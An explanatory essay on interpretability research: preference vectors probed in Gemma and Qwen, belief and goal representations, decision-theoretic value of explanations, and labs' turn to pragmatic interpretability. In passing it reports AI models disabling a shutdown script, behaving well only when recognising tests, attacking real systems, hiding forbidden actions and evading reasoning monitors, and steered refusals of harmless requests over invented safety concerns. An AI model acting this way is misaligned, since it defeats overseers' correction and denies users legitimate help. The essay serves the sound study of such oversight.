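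## Finding preferences and goals inside the network

A fitted utility function and a circuit can both be sound but have no known connection. To connect them, researchers have to find a state inside the network that plays the role the utility function describes. Gilg and colleagues looked for a state that predicts the model's choices, changes when the model's preferences change, and affects those choices when researchers alter it.

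The conditions are needed together, because a state that predicts choices might be a side effect the network never uses, and a state that changes those choices might work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

### Reading a preference from one task

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe to predict utilities from activations on messages that contained a single task, so the model had no other task to compare it with. They call the probe's list of weights the preference vector. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to adjust its settings and kept another 1,000 for testing. Its predictions accounted for about 75 per cent of the variance in Gemma's utilities and 89 per cent in Qwen's. When they left a whole topic, such as mathematics, out of training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlation between its predictions and the utilities fell only from 0.867 to 0.834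 in Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 in Qwen.

A probe could predict a model's utilities well just by recognising kinds of task. If a model assigns low utility to harmful requests, a probe that detects harmful requests will predict many of its utilities. The researchers therefore trained a similar probe on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning. The probes on Gemma and Qwen beat this text-encoder baseline, by a wider margin on topics left out of the training. This is some evidence that they detect more than the kind of task, but Gemma is more than three times the size of the encoder, so its activations might describe the tasks better.

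### Changing the preference but not the task

A better test keeps the task the same and changes how the model values it. Gilg and colleagues told the model in a prompt that it was Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and supplied a reply carrying out each request. They read the probe's score at the end of the reply. The table gives the probe's average score in Gemma for the harmful requests minus its average for the harmless ones.

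| Probe | No persona | "Evil" persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector's scores reversed, while the encoder's only moved closer together. The reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap between the scores shrank without changing sign. The encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed when a prompt told the model to lie, so a reversal alone doesn't show that a probe measures a preference.

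Smaller changes give better evidence. When the researchers added "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt, the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese closely tracked the change in the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). To test whether the probe only detects praise for the subject of the task, they also gave the model conflicting instructions, such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious", along with a maths problem about cheese. Although that prompt leaves open how much the model will like the problem, the change in score still correlated with the change in choices at 0.88.

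### Changing the choice

The evidence for the third condition comes from steering. Across 150 pairs of tasks, each presented in both orders, steering changed how often Gemma chose a task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Gilg and colleagues chose which steering strengths to report after seeing the results, partly to exclude strengths that made the replies incoherent.

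Steering with the vector could push the evil persona towards harmless tasks, which it was prompted to despise. This suggests that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona more closely. Across six personas, steering moved the rate at which the model chose a given task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent on average.

The vector also affects behaviour unrelated to choosing between tasks. Adding it to Gemma's activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. Subtracting it made the model refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns. In long business documents, subtracting it from one harmless passage led Gemma to report a non-existent ethical problem 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when the researchers steered a neutral passage elsewhere. These results fit a general evaluation of things as good or bad better than they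 fit a narrow preference for some tasks over others.

### What the preference vector leaves out

The explanation "Gemma wrote the story because it valued the story more" now has better support than Gemma's choices alone could give it. A vector in Gemma's activations tracks the utilities before Gemma compares the options, and raising or lowering the activations along that vector changes the choice. However, removing the vector barely changed Gemma's choices, so they do not depend on it alone. Gilg and colleagues claim only that such a vector exists, and other vectors at right angles to it also predict the utilities.

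The probe gives a total score but doesn't show which features of the story request raised it or which components calculated it. Steering the words of the tasks works at layers 17 to 26, while patching the end of the message works mainly at layers 28 to 34. The network may therefore evaluate each task first and then store the outcome of the comparison, but nobody has traced the connection between these two stages.

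It is also unclear whose preference the vector represents. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with those Gemma showed without a persona, so a probe that had learned only Gemma's ordinary preferences should predict the evil persona's utilities about that badly. The actual probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with them. So Gemma with and without the evil persona shares some internal representation of value, though the probe accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in the evil persona's utilities.

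Other pairs of personas gave higher correlations, but the probes were strongly biased toward the persona they were trained on. When the researchers trained a probe on one persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the second persona's utilities and at 0.67 with the first's. A probe trained on the ordinary Qwen model was useless on a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and a probe trained on the sadist was useless on the ordinary model. An explanation should therefore attribute the preference to Gemma under a stated prompt, not to Gemma in general.

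### Attitudes as well as concepts

Preferences are one kind of what philosophers call propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it will rain", and a system can believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would record a network's most important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

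A list of active concepts is not enough to identify a system's preferences or goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is still not enough, because the system can hold different attitudes toward it. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has war as its goal.

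Chalmers finds current methods weakest at identifying a system's attitudes, such as whether it believes something or has it as a goal. Sparse autoencoders mostly list concepts. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences and may mention goals, but it is often an inaccurate account of what the network computed. Researchers can train probes to read belief-like states by labeling statements as true or false, but they have no comparable list of a system's goals to train on.

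Decision theory can help researchers find preferences inside the network. Utilities fitted to a model's choices label how strongly it prefers each option, and Gilg and colleagues found the preference vector by training a probe on such labels. The two kinds of explanation depend on each other in this case, because without the utilities the researchers would not have known what to look for in the activations.

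The vector does not fully solve the problem of attitudes, though, because it also separates true statements from false ones. In Gemma, the average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations. The researchers had asked the model to say each statement, so the scores could reflect a preference for saying true things. The vector could also mix wanting with believing, or represent some broader kind of approval. A researcher could separate these explanations by using statements that are true but unwelcome, such as "the patient has died", and checking whether the score depends on whether the statement is true or on how good the outcome is.

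### Standards for an internal belief

Beliefs have had more attention than desires, but the standards for identifying beliefs can be adapted to desires. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network because the usual way of measuring a person's beliefs, offering bets, works poorly on a model that cannot collect winnings and may have no preference for money.

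Accuracy means that the state matches the truth on questions where the model should know the answer. For beliefs to explain why a model performs well, most of its beliefs about familiar facts should be true. But many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on these questions. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had scored above 80 per cent on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

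Coherence means that rewordings of a claim get the same score, that a claim and its negation get opposite scores, and that the method also works on combinations of claims. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the two claims should get opposite scores. Coherence alone is not enough, because a state that represented what most Westerners believe could also pass the test.

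Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects. Without it, a probe trained on geography would reveal nothing about what a model believes about a job applicant. This standard is partly practical. A network might track the truth differently for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation.

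A network uses a state, in this sense, if it relies on that state as an agent relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If someone shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that belief. This is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. For example, true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would say different things.

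Accuracy and use correspond closely to Harding's criteria of information and use. Her criterion of possible misrepresentation adds nothing here, since any state that marks claims as true can mark false ones that way. Coherence and uniformity are further criteria specific to belief.

A preference has no truth to match, so accuracy has to mean agreement with the model's choices. With that change, the standards give a mixed verdict on the preference vector:

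| Standard | Version for preferences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores predict choices on new tasks | Strong in both models |
| Coherence | Rewording a task leaves its score the same, and a combination of tasks gets a score that fits its parts | Still needs a direct test |
| Uniformity | One vector works across topics and personas | Strong across topics, partial across prompted personas, absent for the fine-tuned sadist |
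| Use | Altering the score alters choices, and ordinary choices depend on it | Steering works in Gemma but not in Qwen, and Gemma's choices survive the vector's removal |

The probe assigns each task one number, so its ranking can never contain a cycle, even if the model's choices do. The lack of cycles is therefore not evidence that the model's preferences are coherent. One useful test would be whether a task's score stays the same when the task is described in different ways. Another would be whether an even chance of a story or a legal summary scores halfway between the two.

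### Separating a wrong belief from a different goal

An agent that takes a wrong turn may want to go somewhere else, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Its behaviour often fits both explanations, but reading its beliefs from the network could show which is right. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a whole grid as text, including the walls, its position and a goal square, and moved one step at a time.

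The first tests were behavioural and compared each of the model's moves with the shortest route. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the mistakes did not come from a bias towards one direction. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial.

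In the most revealing test, Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which then had no purpose. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress.

To read the model's beliefs, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. For each square, the probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A probe built as a small non-linear network got about 70 per cent of squares right. On 11-by-11 grids it got 75.7 per cent right, while a linear probe got 39.1 per cent. The decoded map tended to show the agent and the goal on several neighbouring squares, but the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the true one.

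Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map were correct. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

This is a promising way to separate beliefs from goals, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On the real grid, 86.9 per cent of the moves were right, a higher share than on the decoded map. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, the model's moves should fit the map at least as well as they fit the real grid. The researchers suggest that reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal loses information. Allowing several candidate positions improved the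 fit, but it also gave more moves a chance to count as right.

The figure of 57.9 per cent also needs a baseline. If the goal is above and to the right on an open grid, two of the four possible moves are right, so a random move would fit half the time. The decoded map accounted for 88.4 per cent of mistakes on grids with few walls, but only 37.4 per cent in mazes, where there is usually one right move. A fair comparison would randomly alter the real map by as much as the decoded map differs from it, then count how many mistakes the altered map explains. The probe learned from real grids, so when the decoded map is wrong, the error may come from the probe rather than the model.

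The evidence that the model uses the map is also weak. The researchers patched in activations from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the move. Patching one layer at the place where they had read the map did not change the moves.

The results also depended on when the activations were read. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. The model may stop keeping a picture of the grid in an easily readable form once it has decided where to go. Reading the activations at the wrong time could therefore miss a belief that helped produce the decision.

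### Is there a goal to find?

These studies assume that a model has a definite goal or preference for researchers to discover. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from a behavioural definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is pursuing that goal. The standard example is a mouse heading for a piece of cheese in a maze.

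But the mouse's route doesn't show whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, or whether it would still come if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat the cheese. We can always refine the goal with a condition that the behaviour so far hasn't tested. Similarly, the grid-world agent's goal might be to reach the square, to obey the prompt or to play the game as people usually play it.

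Looking inside a network may not be enough to determine its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal states, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that searches for something yellow will find cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, even if nothing in its brain represents cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose neurons track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it.

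Their own experiment adds little to these arguments. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, and running each network on a few examples would probably have shown which task it had learned. Gilg and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues read activations, mostly within one network at a time, so this failure is weak evidence about their probes.

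The argument about the mouse is stronger. No set of tests excludes every variant of a goal, so the argument rules out claims to have found *the* goal of a system, but researchers can still test one stated goal against another. "Reach the square" and "reach the square and collect keys" predict different routes when the key is useless, and the model's detours for keys are evidence against the simpler goal. A researcher could also put a lemon in the maze to find out whether the mouse wants cheese or anything yellow. Chalmers similarly suggests using facts about the environment to interpret a system's states, or describing the states in terms that don't depend on it.

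Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents want. This would help detect dangerous behaviour, but it would not explain why an agent behaved as it did or predict what it would do in a setting nobody had simulated.

### When the utilities and the internal state disagree

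Researchers train the preference vector to match the fitted utilities, so the two will usually agree on ordinary tasks. A disagreement can be more informative, but researchers need further evidence to tell which one is wrong.

Suppose the fitted utilities rank writing a story above making a table, but the internal score ranks the table higher. The researcher could offer the two tasks in a new way, such as by letting the model start on either one instead of answering with a letter. If the model makes the table, the fitted utilities probably reflected a quirk of the original question. If it writes the story, the utilities were right about its choices, and the internal score represents something else or only part of what determines them.

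Qwen's utilities can be read from this direction and are still a good summary of its choices, but steering has not provided evidence that the direction helps to cause those choices. The steering method could be at fault. Gilg and colleagues note that Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer from a single layer.

If researchers searched a model and found no internal state at all, that would be evidence only against the mental reading of preference, and its strength would depend on how thorough the search was. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which would be in a network's activations, from standing attitudes, which would be in its weights. A model might have a standing preference for stories, and no probe could detect that preference until the model received a request for a story.

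Measuring a model's preferences internally could also help where its behaviour is ambiguous. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did not write better essays when good work would supposedly save 60 giant pandas. If a validated preference score rose when the model read the offer, the model would have registered something it preferred without writing any better for it. If the score did not rise, the model may never have treated the pandas as being at stake, and the quality of its essays would be weak evidence of what it prefers.

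## Judging an explanation by the decisions it improves

Researchers can use decision theory to evaluate explanations as well as to explain a model's choices. When they evaluate an explanation, the decision-maker is the person or organization that reads it, such as a company deciding whether to release a model. If the company would have made the same decision without the explanation, the explanation had no value for that decision, however accurate it was.

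### What a check is worth

The decision value of an explanation is the expected payoff from deciding with it, minus the best expected payoff without it. Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 0.2 probability of a serious flaw. Deploying the model pays 10 if it is sound and costs 50 if it is flawed, while holding it back pays 0. Without more evidence, deploying the model has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the company should hold it back.

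Researchers then use an explanation of the model's internals to build a check. It raises an alarm for 90 per cent of flawed models and 10 per cent of sound ones, and the company deploys the model only if there is no alarm.

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no alarm | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Flawed, no alarm | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | −50 | −1.0 |
| Alarm | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
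| Total | 1 | | 6.2 |

The check is therefore worth 6.2. A perfect check would be worth 8.

However, the company may already have a behavioural test that catches 80 per cent of flaws and gives 20 per cent false alarms. That test alone is worth 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 50 = 4.4, so replacing it with the check gains only 1.8. A study that compared the check with no evidence would overstate its value to this company by a factor of more than three.

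If their errors are independent, adding the behavioural test to the check does not help here, because the company should follow the check whenever the two disagree. If a flaw costs 500 instead, a pass on either one alone does not justify deploying, so each is worth nothing by itself. But if the company deploys only models that pass both, its expected payoff is 5.76 − 0.004 × 500 = 3.76.

### Hullman's case for the measure

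The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that calls for "actionable" interpretability are too vague without such a calculation. For example, "detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could describe many different tasks. To define one task, researchers must specify what might be true, what the person can do, what the person sees, and how to score each action in each possible case. They also need to know how often each case occurs together with each thing the person might see.

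Hullman's main complaint about user studies is that researchers often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Suppose that, given the evidence, there is a 30 per cent probability that the company's model is flawed. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible will call it sound. But the company gains 10 from deploying a sound model and loses 50 from deploying a flawed one, so the expected payoff of deploying is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, and her answer looks like a mistake. If the researchers never told her the payoffs, they cannot tell from her answer whether the explanation was inadequate.

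She also recommends asking people what they believe. When the check raises an alarm, the probability of a flaw is 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent. A reviewer who puts it at 10 per cent has misread the evidence. A clearer explanation would probably not help a reviewer who says 69 per cent and deploys anyway, because she has understood the evidence but not acted on it.

Before running a study, researchers can calculate how much anyone could gain from the evidence. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) did this for charts. In one simulated task, an ideal decision-maker would earn $1.57 million without a chart and $1.77 million with one, regardless of the chart's format. A chart could therefore add at most $0.20 million for someone who already made the best possible decision without one. If the possible gain is tiny, the task is a poor test of any explanation.

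Hullman accepts that someone still has to choose the decision problem and that the choice is partly subjective. If the problem is stated, readers can see whether two studies that disagree used different payoffs, evidence or base rates.

### Ideal readers and real ones

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the mathematics. Let s be the true state, a an action, u(a, s) the payoff and v the evidence. An ideal reader with the evidence can expect

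R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ],

which means choosing the best action for each possible v and averaging the results. Without the evidence, the reader must choose one action for all cases and can expect R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]. The value of the evidence is R(V) − R(∅). This is never negative, because an ideal reader can ignore useless evidence.

They prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader if it is a function of inputs and outputs the reader already has. Someone who can multiply perfectly learns nothing from being told that 37 × 43 = 1,591. Explanations of this kind help people only because people cannot extract everything from the data themselves. Guo and colleagues therefore define three measures:

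- The theoretic value is what an ideal reader gains from all the data about a case, compared with knowing only how common each state is.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the available information that people's unaided decisions leave unused.
- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual results when they receive the explanation, preferably measured in a randomised experiment.

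The proof does not apply directly to audits, because it assumes that the reader knows which function produced the explanation, and so which model it came from. That is often what an auditor is trying to find out. Two models can give the same reply to the same prompt through different activations, so even an ideal reader can learn something from the activations that they could not learn from the prompt and reply. This is the best theoretical reason to expect internal access to help.

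Even when the payoffs are unknown, one source of evidence can be better than another for every decision. The company's check is better than its behavioural test in this sense. If someone reversed one in eight of the check's results at random, it would catch 80 per cent of flaws and give 20 per cent false alarms, just like the test. A stricter check that catches 95 per cent of flaws and gives 30 per cent false alarms can't be ranked against the test in this way. It is worth more than the test when a flaw costs 50 (5.1 against 4.4), but less when a flaw costs 20 (1.4 against 1.6).

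### Tests with people and an AI auditor

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people classified texts with help from an AI. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one experiment and whether book and beer reviews were positive in the other. Guo and colleagues also ran their own audit. They trained two transformers on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The auditor had to decide whether a model had learned from toxic comments, and it saw up to five of the most important sparse autoencoder features for each text.

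| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted as important | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |
| Toxic training data | One feature | 0 (−1 to 1) |
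| Toxic training data | Three features | +2 (1 to 3) |
| Toxic training data | Five features | +4 (3 to 5) |

The baseline in each row is the same task without the explanation. Unaided, people captured only about a fifth of the possible gain from spotting fake reviews, so explanations had plenty of room to help. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements lacked. Guo and colleagues point out that their calculation would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment.

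In the audit, three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal reader could use, but the auditor gained only two points from them. Most of the shortfall therefore came from how it used the features. The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for people, who might read the features better or worse. The audit also used only one pair of networks, which could have differed in ways unrelated to toxicity. These limits mean the result demonstrates the method more than it estimates the value of internal access.

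The task was also easier than the exercise that inspired it, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a language model and researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Those researchers had far more possible answers to consider than an auditor who only has to say whether a model learned from toxic comments.

Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of decisions that people made with AI help, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. That result is an average over many tasks, some of which may have left as little room for improvement as the beer reviews did.

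### The turn to usefulness at the laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Under its new approach, called pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a measurable task that stands in for it. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

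One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error without learning how a given error would affect any practical use. It learned more from trying them on actual tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built from their features would work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a similar account of the field, in which attempts to use such features for work like lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

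Another reason was that models had improved. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that better models give researchers better empirical feedback. His example of a useful technique is steering a model to suppress its recognition of tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests but had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a vector for that recognition from its activations, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Relying on the original score would have misled the company about the model it was about to release.

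Examining a model's internals sometimes adds nothing to a developer's decision. DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A circuit analysis might have explained the confusion in more detail, but the developer already knew what to change.

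Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misalignment they do not express in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

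The case for monitoring models' internals is that their written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the company's example, this corresponds to the behavioural test getting worse, which makes a check on the internals more valuable even if the check itself does not improve.

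The case for root-cause investigation comes from incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The answer affects the remedy. For example, if a model attacked a real company because it mistook it for part of an exercise, clearer information about its surroundings might prevent another attack, but that remedy would probably fail if the model had recognized that the target was real.

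In a review of the field, Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and colleagues (2026) instead propose judging explanations by accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and how easily people understand them, according to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*. An explanation could do well on all five without changing anyone's decision, although the reviewers say that understanding a model does not by itself make it safe.

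### The case for full understanding

Critics of the DeepMind approach reply that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, and a rule that favoured work with useful results within ten years might have discouraged them.

Decision theory can count long-term payoffs as well as immediate ones. Suppose a research programme has a 2 per cent chance of producing a check worth 6.2 in each of 1,000 later decisions. Its expected value is 0.02 × 1,000 × 6.2 = 124, far more than that of a tool certain to improve one such decision. But nobody can estimate that probability with any confidence, and an enthusiast could justify almost any project by assuming a slightly higher one.

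A second argument is that the calculation covers only the flaws someone has thought to list. The company can work out the value of checking for toxic training data, but not the value of checking for a flaw it has never imagined. A fuller account of the network might reveal such a flaw. DeepMind's team reports that sparse autoencoders have been most useful for this kind of open-ended search, and it now prefers simpler methods when it already knows what to look for.

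The team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, though its members disagree about how many. It thinks the field already does too much basic science because researchers enjoy it, and recommends that they pause after about two weeks of free exploration to check whether they have found anything testable. Anthropic's team also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalises. Most people in this dispute want both kinds of work, but they disagree about how long a line of research should continue without improving any decision. Their answers depend largely on how soon they expect dangerous systems to arrive.

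### Useful but false

The hotel experiment shows that a false explanation can be useful. The random highlighting contained no information about which words mattered to the AI, yet it raised people's accuracy by seven points. Perhaps it made them read more carefully or trust the AI's prediction more. Either would improve their accuracy without teaching them anything true about the model.

The genuine highlighting helped by ten points, only three more than random highlighting, and the two intervals overlap. A study that compared genuine highlighting only with no explanation would attribute all ten points to the explanation's content. Random highlighting can prevent this mistake, as a placebo does in a drug trial. It is the user-study equivalent of testing an interpretability method on a network with random weights.

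Testing whether an explanation improves decisions therefore cannot replace testing whether it is faithful to the model. Managers of a hotel website who only want their staff to spot more fake reviews may not care why the highlighting works. But someone who wants to correct the model's mistakes needs to know which words it relied on, and random highlighting would send them to the wrong ones.

### When conditions change

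A false explanation is most dangerous when people apply it to cases unlike those it was tested on. Suppose the company's check reads a feature labelled "deception" that actually responds to a style of writing. The researchers tested the check on models they had deliberately made deceptive, all of which happened to share that style. A model that became deceptive in some other way might trigger the check no more often than an honest one.

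The table shows what happens to a company that goes on deploying after every clean result and holding back after every alarm.

| Situation | Best payoff without the check | Payoff from following the check | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 6.2 | +6.2 |
| Check catches only 10% of flaws | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| A flaw costs 500 | 0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Only 2% of models are flawed | 8.8 | 8.72 | −0.08 |

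In the last two rows, the check is as accurate as before and its explanation may still be true, but the decision has changed. When only 2 per cent of models are flawed, the probability of a flaw is only about 16 per cent even after an alarm, which is just low enough to deploy. A company that knew about the change could recalculate, ignore the check and lose nothing.

The second row is worse because the company's own records would still show that the check catches 90 per cent of flaws, and so it would have no warning. With the original payoffs, following the check is better than holding back if it catches more than 28 per cent of flaws, and better than using the behavioural test if it catches more than 72 per cent. To know whether the check is likely to fall below these limits on a new model, the company has to know what the check responds to. With a faithful explanation, the researchers would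 have known that the feature tracks style and could have predicted the failure before it did any harm.

The tasks that laboratories use to measure usefulness have the same weakness. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model thinking something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a set of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly. In a real case, Gilg and colleagues' probe worked on the ordinary Qwen model but not on the version fine-tuned to be a sadist, which is the one a developer would most need to check.
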